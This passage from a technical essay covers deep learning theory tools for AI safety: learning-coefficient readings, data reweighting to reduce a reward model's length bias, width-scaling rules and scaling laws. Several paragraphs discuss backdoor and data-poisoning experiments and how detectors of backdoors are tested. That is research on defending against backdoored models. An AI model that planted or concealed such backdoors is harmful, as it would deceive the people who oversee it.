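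Inside that region, with $a = 10{,}000$, the extra part made up a median of 0.032% of the estimate, so the reading was almost entirely Fisher information. The reading also never converged to a definite value of $\lambda$. Between $a = 10{,}000$ and $a = 1{,}000{,}000$, each tenfold increase in $a$ multiplied the reading by about four, because there was always another group of slightly flatter directions to count.

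Standard Langevin sampling doesn't stay in the region. Ji and colleagues found that it moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions. Their settings for a single head help explain why. In a flat direction, noise alone moves a weight by about 0.06 over 160 steps. The pull back towards the trained value barely limits this movement, since $\gamma = 0.012$ would by itself allow a standard deviation of about 9. A pull strong enough to keep the samples in the region makes them reflect the pull and almost nothing about the loss.

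The sampling hadn't settled either. In about 90% of the single-component estimates checked, the loss was still rising during the last 60 steps. Averaging over only those steps nearly doubled the typical estimate but left the ranking of the components almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.99. This fits Murfet's advice to trust comparisons more than absolute values.

The usual readings are still meaningful despite these problems. They may measure how the network responds to fairly large disturbances. That could also explain why they match compressibility so well, since storing weights with fewer bits is a disturbance too. But such a reading is not the $\lambda$ of the theorems, which describe the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

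The standard estimates did follow the general development of one new ability. During training, it became much easier to read off from the model's internal activity how far back the last unclosed bracket was. A typical component's estimate had a correlation of about 0.7 with this improvement over the whole of training, but only about 0.05 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so the estimates gave almost no information about when the improvement happened.

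### An alarm for new structure

The stages in small transformers and the peak during grokking suggest that the kind of alarm Hoogland and colleagues had in mind in 2023 is possible in small networks. Developers might even respond to such an alarm by reweighting the data to push the coefficient in the direction they want. The evidence for Pythia-1B is weaker, because a useful alarm must be well timed and specific to one part of the model.

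Redundancy could also hide how much components matter. In Pythia-1B, removing any one of the eight attention heads in the first layer does fairly little, but removing all eight does far more damage than the individual effects would suggest. The sum of the heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of their separate effects for changes between checkpoints. Its correlation with the effect of removing all eight was 0.03. Measurements of pairs of components did a little better, but their correlation with the pairs' joint effects was only about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

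False alarms would be a problem at this scale. With 144 components and 153 intervals between checkpoints, there are about 22,000 changes to check. A false alarm rate of 1% would leave people with about 220 false leads to investigate, in a model that is tiny by current standards. Ji and colleagues and Cullen and colleagues compared their readings with changes they already knew about, and neither group set a threshold in advance and counted mistakes.

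After an alarm of this kind, someone would still have to test the model or study its components to find out what had formed. It might be something harmless, such as a better grasp of grammar. But the alarm could save work by narrowing the search to a few checkpoints and components, if the readings were reliable enough.

The choice of inputs may be the hardest part. Ji and colleagues measured the geometry on bracket strings because they were looking for a bracket circuit. At the end of training, a sampled estimate of the coefficient ranked the components in an order similar to that of their causal effects, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where they hadn't identified a circuit. A developer worried about a specific ability can choose inputs that use it, but could often test for the ability directly. To look for a danger nobody has thought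 of, the developer would have to take readings on general text, where a new structure that affects only a few inputs would be easy to miss.

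## Reweighting training data by its predicted effect

Patterning, a method based on singular learning theory, reverses attribution. A developer chooses a change in the model, and the method uses susceptibilities to calculate how much weight to give each training example when retraining the model.

### From a covariance to a set of weights

In physics, a susceptibility describes how strongly something responds to a small outside influence, such as how magnetised a metal becomes in a weak magnetic field. *Structural Inference* (2025) applied the idea to neural networks, where the influence is a shift in the training distribution and the response is the change in the posterior average of some property $\phi$.

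Suppose the shift takes a little weight from all the training examples and gives it to example $j$. Up to a constant factor, the response is

$$\chi_j = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell_j - \bar\ell)$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on example $j$ and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss over the training set. This is the Bayesian influence function with one addition, the average loss, which appears because the extra weight for one example comes out of all the others. Researchers estimate it in the same way.

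When the property is the parameter $w$ of the model fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 10, the four susceptibilities $\chi_j$ are −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 1.5. If $s_j$ is the change in the weight of example $j$, the predicted change in $w$ is the sum of $\chi_j s_j$ over the four examples.

With several properties, the susceptibilities form a matrix $\chi$ with a row for each property and a column for each training example. The predicted changes are then $\Delta\mu = \chi s$. To use this in reverse, the developer chooses $\Delta\mu$ and solves for $s$. Many solutions exist, because there are far more examples than properties. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, written $\chi^\dagger$, gives the solution with the smallest sum of squared changes:

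$$s = \chi^\dagger \Delta\mu = \chi^\top(\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

The factor $\chi^\top$ gives more weight to examples that push the properties in the desired directions. The inverse in the middle corrects for overlap, since two properties may usually move together when the developer wants to move only one.

To move $w$ from 4 to 4.5, the formula gives the four numbers weights of 0.88, 0.92, 0.96 and 1.24. Retraining with these weights gives exactly 4.5, because the weights still sum to 4 and the weighted mean is therefore linear in them. A target of 9 would give the first number a weight of −0.2, so training would have to push the model away from that example. For a network, the prediction is reliable only for small changes.

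### Choosing between two rules for brackets

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested the idea on small transformers. In a language model with 3 million parameters, they used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to induction, then multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 2 or 4. With a multiplier of 0, the attention heads responsible for induction hardly formed. With larger multipliers they formed earlier, and models trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three such heads instead of one or two. This is a fairly weak test, because anyone would expect a model to learn less from tokens that training ignores. Measuring the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

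Their other experiment is more interesting because it resembles the coin game. Transformers had to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets was properly nested. The training data contained no sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. Its answers on the sequences left out of training showed which rule it had learned.

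Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, singular learning theory predicts that the posterior will favour the one with the lower local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's by measuring susceptibilities in networks that had already learned one rule or the other. The sequences that most raised the nesting solution's coefficient relative to the counting solution's were nearly always properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject such sequences, so their labels alone don't favour either rule.

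Wang and Murfet replaced about 18% of the training data with sequences of this kind and trained 100 new networks. Average accuracy on the missing sequences fell from 31% to 0.4%, which means all 100 networks had learned to count. A second dataset, meant to favour nesting, raised the average to 50%.

Both changes went in the intended direction, but the second worked for an unexpected reason. The new examples were supposed to raise the counting solution's coefficient. Instead they lowered both coefficients, and lowered the nesting solution's more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a prediction based on small shifts.

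The method also required networks that had learned each rule, so a developer whose models all learn the wrong rule would have nothing to compare them with. Wang and Murfet looked at the examples the formula weighted most extremely, worked out what these had in common, and generated more like them, rather than using the weights directly.

### Reducing a reward model's bias towards long answers

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the formula's weights to a much larger model and a problem that developers actually face. RLHF usually involves a reward model, which scores answers so that training can push a chatbot towards higher scores. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. In open datasets, the preferred answer is the longer one 56–63% of the time. Reward models exaggerate this into a strong preference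 for length, and chatbots learn to get higher scores by writing longer answers.

RM-Bench, a test with 1,327 prompts, measures this bias. It has right and wrong answers in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. The right answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the styles match on the Normal split, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style on the Hard split. A pair counts as correct if the reward model scores the right answer higher.

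Wang and colleagues started with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and trained it as a reward model on 74,508 preference pairs. They then reweighted the pairs as follows:

1. They estimated how each training pair affected the average loss on the three splits.
2. They chose the target $\Delta\mu = (2, -1, -2)$, which raises the loss on Easy and lowers it on Normal and Hard.
3. They gave each pair the weight $1 + \alpha(\chi^\dagger\Delta\mu)_j$, with the strength $\alpha$ set to 250.
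4. About 5% of the weights were negative. For those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers and made the weight positive, which is only roughly equivalent.
5. They trained new reward models from Gemma 2 9B on the reweighted pairs, using five random seeds.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark with its own prompts. The last row is a variant with a more detailed target.

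| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the three-loss target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard (with a standard error of 1.2) and fell by 14.0 on Easy. Overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points and the RewardBench 2 score by 1.4. Reducing a preference for long answers unavoidably loses some accuracy on Easy, because that preference favors right answers there and wrong ones on Hard. The Normal split better measures how well the model judges content, and accuracy there fell by 1.5 points. So the new model was less biased, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that ignored style and judged content as well as the original would score about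 70.6 on all three splits, which is higher than either target's overall score.

The improvement was also uneven. On Hard, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% for chat prompts but hardly changed for code. The weights seem to have acted mainly on length, since they tended to be lower when the preferred answer was much longer but had almost no correlation with lists or headings among pairs of similar length. Length wasn't the whole explanation, though, because accuracy fell by 41 points on Easy and 9 on RewardBench 2 when Wang and colleagues weighted the pairs by length alone. They tried only one version of this method, so a tuned version might do better.

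### Tracing a side effect

The worst side effect was on prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The right answer to these prompts helps the user instead of refusing. Accuracy on the Easy version fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Refusals are usually short, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the reweighting had made the model less likely to give long, helpful answers. They searched the training data for pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long, and found 2,112, less than 3% of the data. The average weight of these pairs was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. More than a quarter had negative weights, so after the swap these pairs trained the model to prefer the refusal.

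Wang and colleagues then set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and trained again. The drop on the Easy version shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard was still 14.6. The changed weights on this small class of pairs had therefore caused about 70% of the drop. Because retraining confirmed it, this result is better supported than many attribution results, although the researchers already had a good idea of what to look for.

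The fifteen-loss target avoids most of this problem. It has a separate loss for each split in each of five categories: chat, code, mathematics, harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In each category, the target raises the Easy loss, lowers the Hard loss, and leaves the Normal loss alone. Accuracy on the Easy version of the harmless prompts fell by only 1.7 points. The gain on Hard was smaller, at 10.2 points, but overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 1.7 points.

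This target required more drastic changes to the data, with 18% of the pairs swapped. It also reduced the weight of a large group of pairs that mostly helped the model, because they helped more on Easy than on Hard. This may partly explain why accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points.

### Reusing the weights on other models

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's recent B200 chips, so Wang and colleagues checked whether the same data weights would help other models. The three-loss weights from Gemma 2 9B raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points in Gemma 2 27B. They raised it by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, in Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different family.

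If the data weights also transferred to much larger models, developers could do the compute-intensive measurements on a small model. So far, the largest model tested is only three times the size of the one the weights came from.

### Two other ways to reduce the bias

A developer can also edit the finished reward model instead of changing the training data. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with formatting and one without. They ran a reward model on these pairs and used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that responded strongly and consistently to the formatting. Then they set the top ten features to zero whenever the model scored an answer. This needs no retraining, but it needs a sparse autoencoder that suits the model.

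The table shows how far each method moved accuracy on RM-Bench, in percentage points.

| Method | Base model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, three-loss target | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Patterning, weights from Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −1.0 |
| Patterning, weights from Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
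| SteerRM | Gemma 2 2B | −4.3 | −0.1 | +5.7 | +0.4 |
| SteerRM | Llama 3.1 8B | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +1.2 |
| SteerRM, features found using RM-Bench answers | Llama 3.1 8B | −6.9 | −0.5 | +13.2 | +2.0 |

Wang and colleagues compare their 14.2 points with the 13.2 in the last row, which they call SteerRM's strongest result. But Sun and colleagues report larger gains when they removed features found in one reward model from other reward models. In one case, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and 0.6 overall. In another, it rose by 28.4 on Hard but fell by 6.5 overall.

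The Hard score is a poor measure by itself because a method can raise it just by making the model penalize elaborate answers. Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder edit, subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the model's internal activity. In one model, this raised accuracy on Hard from 47.3% to 81.5% but lowered accuracy on Easy to 20.8% and overall accuracy to about chance.

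The most common remedy in industry is better data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after checks by people and language models. Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project over about nine months. The best reward model trained only on those 26 million pairs, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. The Normal score is the most impressive difference from patterning because it means that this model became much better at judging content. Careful selection mattered as well as quantity, since adding 12 million unchecked pairs in an earlier test hardly helped.

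These figures don't come from a controlled comparison, because the reward models differed in base model, training data and initial level of bias. The base model alone can matter a great deal. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same 26 million pairs as the Llama model, it scored 70.1% on Hard, 16 points lower. The curated dataset also has about 350 times as many pairs as the one used for patterning. A fair test would apply patterning and SteerRM to the same reward model and give each the same amount of tuning. Developers could also combine patterning with curation by reweighting the data that remain after the checks.

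### Tuning on the test

The larger problem is that Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench twice, to calculate the weights and to measure the improvement. They also looked at RewardBench 2 scores when choosing the target and strength, so neither benchmark was an untouched test. (Liu and colleagues, by contrast, removed training pairs that overlapped with benchmark prompts.)

The reward model still had little chance to memorise particular RM-Bench answers, because it never trained on them and the formula used only three average losses from the benchmark. But the weights may suit RM-Bench's prompts and styles better than the answers a reward model would score in use. One reason to worry is that the fifteen-loss target raised the overall score on RM-Bench but lowered the score on RewardBench 2. Calculating the weights from half of the RM-Bench prompts and testing on the other half would show how well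 the improvement carries over to new prompts. The next step would be to train a chatbot with the new reward model and see whether its answers become less padded. Wang and colleagues have not done this.

The experiment is also a limited test of the theory because the change is so large. At the strength Wang and colleagues used, the formula predicts that the average loss on Easy will rise by about 2. A reward model that guesses has a loss of only 0.69, so this is far too large a change for a first-order prediction. Wang and colleagues accept that the theory supplied only a direction, and that its usefulness at this strength is an experimental finding. Taking smaller steps, with new measurements in between, would follow the theory more closely. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) already estimates susceptibilities at data distributions other than the original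 one, but repeating the measurements on a model the size of Gemma 2 9B would mean repeating the most resource-intensive part of the method.

The experiment also doesn't show that patterning requires singular learning theory. The pseudo-inverse works with any matrix of estimated influences, including one computed from classical influence functions or dot products of gradients. Wang and colleagues did not try these alternatives.

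## Designing experiments on small models that carry over to large ones

Wang and colleagues could test their Gemma 2 9B data weights on a model three times the size. Most safety researchers have to extrapolate much further. They experiment on models small enough to train many times, and hope the results also hold for frontier models.

Researchers usually check whether a small-model result carries over by repeating the experiment at several sizes and looking for a trend. Suppose they train a narrow network and a wide one on poisoned data with the same learning rate, and the wide one learns the backdoor from fewer examples. Bigger models may be more vulnerable, or the learning rate may be too high for the wide network, so that each poisoned example changes it more than it should. In the second case, the trend would disappear once the researchers chose better settings.

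In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should train a language model about 5.4 times as large. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind put the figure at about 3.2. Porian and colleagues' *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traced the disagreement partly to how the OpenAI team had counted compute. The rest came from training settings that didn't suit every model size. The learning rate took too long to reach its full value in the smallest models, and the team hadn't retuned the optimiser for each size.

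### Equal changes at every width

The maximal update parameterisation addresses this problem for changes in width. It mainly requires each training step to change each layer's output by about the same amount in a wide network as in a narrow one. If the change grows with width, training eventually becomes unstable, and if it shrinks towards zero, a very wide network stops learning features, as in the neural tangent kernel description.

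A hidden layer with $n$ inputs, each about 1 in size, has outputs $h_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$. The starting weights are random, so positive and negative terms partly cancel and the sum grows only like $\sqrt n$. Starting weights of size $1/\sqrt n$ therefore keep the outputs about 1 in size.

The changes made by training don't cancel in this way. Most developers of language models use an optimiser called Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step. The gradient for $W_{ij}$ is $s_i x_j$, where $s_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_i$. Adam therefore moves the weight by about $-\eta\,\text{sign}(s_i)\,\text{sign}(x_j)$, and on the same input the output changes by

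$$\Delta h_i \approx -\eta\,\text{sign}(s_i)\sum_j |x_j|$$

Every term in the sum is positive, so the change grows in proportion to $n$, and the learning rate has to fall in proportion to $1/n$ to compensate.

Suppose the inputs have an average size of 0.8. In a layer of width 256 with a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes each output by about 0.2. In a layer eight times as wide (2,048), the same learning rate changes each output by about 1.6, which is more than the output's original size. Cutting the learning rate to one eighth, 0.000125, brings the change back to 0.2.

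Other layers need different rules. A language model's first layer looks up a list of numbers for each token rather than computing a sum that gets longer with width, so its learning rate stays the same. Plain gradient descent also needs different rules from Adam, because the gradients get smaller as the network gets wider.

Developers had already found by trial and error that larger models need lower learning rates. In the Pythia family, the model with 6.9 billion parameters is eight times as wide as the one with 70 million, and its developers used a learning rate about eight times lower.

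### Where the width rules work and where they fail

The best-known demonstration is *Tensor Programs V* (2022), in which Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the resulting settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model's results were better than those published for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took about 7% as much compute as the pretraining.

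Later tests have shown that the rules depend on weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. In the usual version of Adam with weight decay, each step multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. Cutting $\eta$ for a wider network therefore weakens the decay too. "Independent" weight decay multiplies the weights by $1-\lambda$, whatever the learning rate. According to *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), the best learning rate carries over well in long runs only with the independent version. The evidence includes language models with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens.

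In a rough calculation that treats successive updates as unrelated, each update adds about $\eta^2$ to the square of a weight, while ordinary decay removes $2\eta\lambda W^2$. The two balance when $W^2 = \eta/(2\lambda)$, so each step is then a fraction $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ of the weight. At eight times the width, that fraction is about 2.8 times smaller. With independent decay, the learning rate drops out and the fraction settles at $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ at every width.

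The theory's rule makes relative updates smaller in wider networks, but in long runs the settings that transfer best eventually undo this. The derivation assumes that updates line up closely with the layer's inputs, which may be true only early in training. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) similarly cites research in which the rules helped mainly early on, unless the researchers adjusted weight decay.

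Even when the best learning rate carries over, the models aren't necessarily better. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) tested the width rules on models with about 10 to 500 million parameters that learn from records of what users do. Across four sizes, the best learning rate varied by a factor of 2 under the width rules and by a factor of 5 under the usual settings. But the usual settings gave a lower loss at every size. A company would probably choose the lower loss, whereas someone who wants a fair comparison between sizes might accept a slightly worse model so that the best learning rate changes less from one size to the next.

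Researchers have also extended the rules to other designs. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) covers mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The experts' learning rate falls with width, but the router's doesn't. The tests vary width and training length separately, which is sensible given the trouble with long runs. There has been less progress on mathematical proof. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits a 2026 paper with the first formal proof that the best learning rate carries over across widths, but that proof is for networks with no nonlinear functions.

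### Fitting the settings by experiment

A lab can also skip the derivation and fit a formula to experiments. It trains many small models with different settings, finds the best learning rate for each amount of compute, and extrapolates to larger amounts. In the formula DeepSeek published in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), the best learning rate is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.125, so it falls by about 25% with each tenfold increase in compute.

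A fitted formula includes the effects of depth, batch size and training length, which the basic width rules leave out, but it takes many more training runs, and a change of architecture or data may make it wrong. The leading companies publish few details of how they train their models, so outsiders can't say with much confidence which approach these companies use now. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* describes the width rules as a cornerstone of efficient training at scale. Simon and colleagues list the transfer of settings from small to large models among theory's practical benefits, but admit that theory plays little role in everyday practice.

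The most reliable method for a safety experiment is probably to try several learning rates at every model size and compare the models at their best settings. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026), a comparison of language-model architectures, combines this with the width rules. It tested a full grid of learning rates and widths for each of three architectures, with two random seeds, and checked that the best rate at the smallest width was still best at the larger ones. The remaining experiments could then use the rule. The paper also divided the learning rate by width in the same way for later fine-tuning, the stage that many safety researchers control.

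These methods all choose the learning rate that gives the lowest loss. That doesn't guarantee that a backdoor, or a preference for "move right" over "go to the coin", will be equally likely at every size. Some evidence suggests that more than the loss carries over. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), compared networks of different widths under scaling rules of this kind. On a simple image task, sufficiently wide networks gave nearly the same answers on individual test images throughout training. On harder tasks, including language modelling, differences between widths grew during training. So a small model may be a good guide to a large one early in training but a poorer one later.

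### What a loss curve can forecast

Scaling laws help with a different design decision, how much data to give each model. A common form of the law is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. Engineers fit the other constants to small runs. They can then work out which combination of $N$ and $D$ gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. The DeepMind fit from 2022 suggested about 20 tokens per parameter.

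Such a forecast applies to one way of training, and developers keep changing how they train. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out set of the company's own code. Researchers at the AI evaluator METR fitted two straight lines to these losses and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026).

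Extending the old line from February to November would have given a fall of about 0.017, which raises the typical probability of the correct token by less than 2%. The new line gives a fall of 0.117, which raises it by about 12%.

This doesn't refute scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, because METR's lines relate loss to date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help show whether OpenAI was moving along an old curve or had found a better one. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a mundane explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the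 figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that the whole pattern is a measurement artefact, but adds that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

Loss is an even weaker guide to particular behaviours. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar pretraining losses, though they came out almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, released in the same period, had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling laws, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model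 will be after pretraining. But that forecast doesn't cover which abilities will appear. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

Pachocki has nevertheless proposed using loss for safety. AI companies would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and wouldn't pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. For this, loss has to track general capability but not to predict any particular behaviour. However, Lorica notes that Anthropic has warned that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

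### Comparing models of different sizes

The poisoning study by Souly and colleagues is a good example of a safety experiment that used scaling laws. Models of every size got the same amount of text per parameter, so each was about as well trained for its size as the others, and the researchers could separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

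Many safety researchers start from models that someone else has pretrained, so they can't control how the training setup changes with size. The models in one family may differ in more than size. Google, for instance, trained the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 to imitate a larger model's predictions, but trained the 27-billion version directly on text. A difference between the 9-billion and 27-billion versions could therefore come from size or training method, and no rule for scaling learning rates can separate the two.

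Loss is also a poor measure when the experiment changes the training data, as a test of data filtering does. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they couldn't fairly compare the models by their loss on one fixed dataset, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. This score was noisier, so they trained with several seeds. They found that better data had improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold, but they only tested training runs of up to $10^{19}$ operations, which is tiny by current standards.

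The ranking could change with scale even if every setting were right. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes changes that help little or even do harm in small training runs but become more valuable as compute grows. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. A safety technique could follow the same pattern, and researchers who tested it only on small models would discard it. Testing at three or more sizes would at least show whether the benefit was growing.

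The number of seeds an experiment needs depends on the behaviour being studied. In Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, networks trained on the same data could learn different rules. If two rules are equally likely, three runs will all learn the same one a quarter of the time, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a reliable result. When an outcome is all or nothing, a hundred runs of a tiny model may be more informative than three runs of a bigger one. Scaling the learning rate correctly removes a systematic difference between model sizes, but not this randomness.

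Researchers also have to choose which checkpoints to compare. If a large model learns a skill by step 400 and a small one by step 1,000, a comparison at step 500 will make the skill seem to depend on model size. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousand steps, so researchers can see such early differences. Theory can suggest when to look more closely or intervene, as when Lee and colleagues gave extra weight to repeated patterns just as the induction circuit began to form.

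### When theory narrows the search

*Against theory-motivated experimentation in science* (Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, 2021) gives a general argument against using theory to choose experiments. It simulates groups of scientists who explore an artificial world, share what they find and form theories about it. Each theory is a small neural network that learns to compress the scientist's observations. Some scientists choose experiments to confirm their theory, some to falsify it, some to settle disagreements between theories, some to find observations unlike earlier ones, and some at random.

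The experimenters who chose experiments at random ended up with the best theories. Those who tried to confirm or falsify theories, or to settle disagreements, collected a narrower set of observations, which was easier to explain. Their theories fitted their own data well but described the wider world poorly, and they had no way of noticing. Dubova wrote in a comment on a blog post about the work that all three researchers had expected falsification and tests between rival theories to work best. They ran many further simulations and found no setting in which a theory-guided strategy did better than choosing experiments at random.

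Jessica Hullman replied in a blog post, *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022). Hullman finds the worry about narrow data plausible, but points out that sampling at random requires first deciding what to sample from, which already involves a theory of what matters. Human scientists may also learn less when they have no expectations for the data to contradict. Dubova agreed that perfectly neutral experiments are probably impossible. When the paper came out in a journal in February 2026, the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026) reported that Dubova thought it too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

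The objection matters little for the width rules, which set a learning rate and leave the researcher free to study anything. It matters more for a programme that looks for phase transitions in the small networks where its theory predicts them. Ji and colleagues, for example, got much less informative readings on ordinary text than on the bracket strings they had chosen to suit their circuit.

Suppose a backdoor detector catches 90% of backdoors triggered by a single token and 20% of those triggered by a topic, and that 10% of real backdoors are triggered by a single token and the rest by a topic. Researchers who test it only on single-token backdoors, because their theory deals with those, will report a 90% success rate. On a random sample of real backdoors, the detector would catch 27%.

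Hullman suggests a middle course in which researchers spell out the full range of cases their claim covers and sample from it. Hullman's example comes from research on overconfidence, where asking whether Rome or New York lies further south misleads people because the question is unusual. Drawing pairs from a list of all large cities would test them more fairly. For backdoors, researchers could list the kinds of trigger, behaviour and poisoning rate they care about and draw combinations at random, and do the same for training settings. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), a related simulation of scientists at work, draws every core parameter at random in each of its 2,301 runs. This makes the results noisier, but a pattern that appears across all the runs is unlikely to depend on one lucky choice of settings.

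## Whether purely empirical work would have produced the same tools more cheaply

Critics of deep learning theory generally accept that tools such as the width rules work, but they doubt that the theory was needed to produce them. A theory deserves credit for a by-product only up to $k$, the cost of getting the same thing another way. Nobody has measured $k$ for any of these tools, but the history of each tool and the cost of the alternatives allow a rough estimate.

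### Where the tools came from

Influence functions are older than deep learning theory. Frank Hampel introduced them in 1974 in robust statistics, which studies how to draw sound conclusions from data that may contain errors. In 1977 Dennis Cook published a related measure for linear regression, where one can calculate the effect of deleting an observation exactly, without fitting the model again. When the model is just the mean of $n$ numbers, deleting a number that lies $r$ above the mean changes the mean by

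$$\Delta w = -\frac{r/n}{1-1/n}$$

For the 10 in the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, this gives $-1.5/0.75 = -2$, the true change. The influence function gives only the numerator, −1.5. Deng and colleagues also connect influence functions with the jackknife, an older procedure that refits a model with each observation left out in turn. The formula is in effect a shortcut for this refitting.

Some of the later repairs came from research on optimisers, such as K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse designed to speed up training. TRAK draws more on deep learning theory, since Park and colleagues started from the linear approximation behind the neural tangent kernel.

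Watanabe found the learning coefficient in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, where mathematicians call it the real log canonical threshold. The difficulty is that the loss of a neural network often isn't bowl-shaped near its minimum. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 gets round this by changing coordinates until the loss is a simple product of powers. If the loss then behaves like $u^{2k}$ and a small patch of area like $u^h$, the coordinate $u$ gives the value

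$$\frac{h+1}{2k}$$

and $\lambda$ is the smallest such value. (This $k$ is just an exponent, not a cost.) Take the loss $u^2+v^2$ and write $v = us$. The loss becomes $u^2(1+s^2)$ and the area element becomes $|u|\,du\,ds$, so $k = 1$, $h = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, as it should be for a disc. Nobody needs this machinery for a disc, but it also works for shapes whose exponent nobody could guess.

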